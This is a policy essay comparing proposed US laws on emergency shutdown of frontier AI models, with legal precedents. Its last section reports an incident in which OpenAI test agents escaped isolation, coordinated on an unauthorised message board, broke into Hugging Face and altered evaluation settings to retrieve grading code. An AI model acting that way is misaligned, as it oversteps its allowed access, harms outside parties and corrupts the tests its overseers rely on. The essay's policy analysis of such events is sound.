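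Mowshowitz opposed requiring a court hearing before officials could block a model. He thinks mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so officials should be able to take a model down at once and defend the decision afterwards. He added that the company's chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He takes the risk of abuse seriously, especially officials using threats to get their way, but thinks a formal power that companies could quickly challenge would be much better than what happened in June.

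This disagreement depends on how likely an attack is while the court decides, and how much damage it would do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a court needs ten days and that losing the model costs $50 million a day, or $500 million in total. If the feared attack would do $100 billion of damage, switching the model off is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an attack in those ten days by more than half a percentage point. Most suspected weaknesses would not create that much risk in such a short period, so the court could go first. The risk would probably exceed that threshold if officials had just watched a model escape from its developer's control. Irreversible loss of control would do far more than $100 billion of damage, which is why Mowshowitz puts little weight on the cost of a ten-day shutdown.

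Amodei distanced himself from the draft in December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read it. He said some congressional offices had asked for the text, his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and the language overriding state law was too broad. He also said the company's position had not changed. If that position is still the June framework, the draft's imminence condition should be removed, but he singled out the wording on state law.

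### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is close to what Mowshowitz wants. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination" that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The Secretary would first have to give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent, in which case the Secretary would have to explain the urgency in writing.

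The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to hand over the evidence and show that it was adequate. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Anyone who knowingly defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

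The bill fills many of the gaps in the June order. An emergency order would have to describe where the danger came from, what the company could do about it and what would end the restriction. The Secretary could also impose a narrower restriction than a shutdown, for example by forbidding one use of a model or requiring a particular safeguard.

The FRONTIER Act's protection against mistakes is weaker than it looks. The Secretary would choose the officer who runs the hearing. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and could then overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. An order that lasted 18 days, as the June restrictions did, could begin and end without any judge considering whether the evidence supported it.

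The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop some improvised orders, but an official could avoid the rule by giving a different reason. The June letter cited foreign military intelligence, which need not involve a catastrophe.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a separate test for the evaluators who inspect the largest developers. These evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. But the Secretary would not have to apply this test before issuing an emergency order, so a model could pass it and still be suspended.

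The scope threshold also creates a gap. An emergency order would have to name a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in Anthropic's framework. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of that model and any later model, whatever its size, whose training relied substantially on the named model's outputs or weights. But it could not cover a smaller model developed independently, however dangerous. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

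### What counts as imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the deaths could be years away, so the imminence requirement would exclude almost nothing. The model with a 1% yearly chance of helping to kill 4,000 people would meet it on the day of its release, as long as 1% counted as "material".

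The US Supreme Court read an environmental law in much the same way in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), holding that buried waste can pose an imminent danger if the threat exists now, even if nobody will feel the effects until later. A judge could read "imminent" in Anthropic's draft like this too, which would make the draft much less restrictive than its critics fear. But a company's lawyers would argue for the narrower meaning, and the judge would not have to defer to the Commerce Department's interpretation.

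Cimino compared the power in Anthropic's draft to officials' power over urgent dangers at work. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Labor Secretary ask a federal court to stop work wherever a danger "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" immediately, or before the ordinary procedures could remove it. The risk of a single death is enough, so if an inspector finds a man digging in a deep trench with unsupported walls, the Secretary does not have to show that a collapse would kill 50 others.

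The comparison therefore counts against the draft's threshold of more than 50 casualties, since the law cited in its defense has a threshold of one. Emptying a trench for an afternoon inconveniences a few people, while switching off a popular model may affect hundreds of millions. On a sliding scale, the more burdensome order should require more harm, but that explains only part of the difference between the thresholds.

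The law's treatment of time is more useful. Section 13 counts a danger as imminent if it could cause harm before inspections, citations and fines would correct it. The test sets no fixed number of days and depends instead on how slow the alternatives are. A plan to publish a dangerous model's weights next week would meet this test if the next audit was six months away. If the model ran only on the company's servers, officials would often have time to use an ordinary procedure first.

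Section 13 also protects against officials who do too little. A court can stop the work for up to five days without hearing from the employer. If the Labor Secretary arbitrarily refuses to act, a worker in danger can ask a court to order the Secretary to seek a halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could challenge an emergency order, but the section on those orders gives the public no right to demand one, even people living near the likely target of an attack.

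In the other precedent, the feared harm was enormous and distant. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. American judges almost never grant such requests, and the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling on the Pentagon Papers suggested that the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

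In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren doubted that the magazine's article would give anyone a bomb soon. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, and he accepted that only a country with a large industry and many skilled scientists could use the information. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. He barred the article, reasoning that wrongly barring it would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war.

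Warren described the danger as immediate, though the harm he had in mind would have taken years. Publication would immediately have ended any chance of preventing that harm, because nobody can withdraw a published secret. In effect, he let the harm's severity and irreversibility make up for its being unlikely and far off, much as Joel Feinberg's account of the harm principle would allow.

The ban on *The Progressive*'s article lasted about six months and probably protected very little, since other people could put the same facts together. In September 1979, another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. As a result, no higher court ever decided whether Warren had been right, so a judge considering a ban on publishing model weights would not have to follow him.

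### Banning traits instead of harms

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one listed "precursor" trait, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). Nobody would have to decide when to act or estimate how many people a system might kill, because Congress would already have decided that the listed traits were too dangerous.

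Blocking a model because it has certain traits resembles the American policy on pathogen research, which withholds money from experiments that would give a microbe certain properties. Both approaches are attractive because testers can look for a trait long before anyone is hurt. For a danger with no precedent, such as permanent loss of control, a trait may be the only thing officials can observe in time.

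A ban based on a list of traits can cover traits that are common and mostly harmless. If the list included the ability to write software that improves an AI model, the ban would cover tools that programmers use every day, and would stop a great deal of useful work to prevent a small amount of dangerous work. Supporters would still have to explain why this trait, at this level, makes a catastrophe likely enough to justify a ban. Casar seems to have moved towards a shorter list. In November he called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

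### The break-in at Hugging Face

The four triggers can be compared by applying them to an event in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of some of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. Instead, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so more to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test than to steal the answers. OpenAI's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), describes a further incident on July 19. Five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research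 computers, change the settings of an evaluation and retrieve private grading code.

The known damage was modest. The agents entered another company's systems without permission and obtained private information, but nobody is reported to have been hurt. Investigating and repairing a break-in like this can cost millions of dollars, but a total near $100 million would be surprising. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It could be called a near-catastrophe only in the sense that something similar could have gone much worse.

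The table assumes that each bill had already been in force and that the models were large enough to be covered.

| Bill | Could officials have acted before the break-in? | Could they have acted after it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, if an evaluator had noticed the danger | Probably |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Yes, if an internal test counts |
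| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, under the pause | Yes |

Under Anthropic's draft, before the break-in, the Commerce Department could have shown a court only high scores on cyber tests and perhaps some agents sending messages they should not have sent. Afterwards it could have shown an escape, which is one of the draft's three sources of danger. But the court would still have had to find an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were only trying to find out how they were being scored, and that better isolation would prevent another escape.

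METR's finding about motive is only partly reassuring. Agents that wanted to destroy things would have been more dangerous. But hundreds of agents attacked an outside company over something as trivial as a scoring rule, so they might have attacked a hospital's computers if those had stood in the way.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have used that argument to find a "foreseeable and material" risk of a much worse incident. A court would have asked only whether the finding was reasonable, and I think it would have struggled to call the finding arbitrary. The bill also covers internal use, so it would have applied even though the agents were in a company test and not on sale. The Secretary could have allowed testing to continue if the agents had no route to the internet. Acting before the incident would have been harder. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records might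 have found the message board in time, but somebody would have had to recognise it as the start of something dangerous.

The Kill Switch Act would let the government intervene only after an incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The break-in was far below both figures, so only the loss-of-control ground would have applied. That ground lets officials respond to a dangerous kind of event without waiting for a bad outcome. A rule like this might have helped before Three Mile Island, when a similar fault at another reactor had done no damage and led to no order.

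It is less clear whether the bill covers this event. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes a power over deployed models and says the bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training computation cost more than $100 million. OpenAI is large enough, but an unreleased model in a test may not count as deployed and earns nothing. The sponsors presented the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, so they probably did not write it with this case in mind. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that it applies to internal testing would settle the question.

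Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could clearly have prevented the break-in, because its pause on advanced AI development would not have depended on anyone noticing a warning sign. It would also have stopped many tests that harmed nobody, including some that help developers make models safer.

None of these bills was in force, and the government responded through the courts. On November 16, about four months after the break-in, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.
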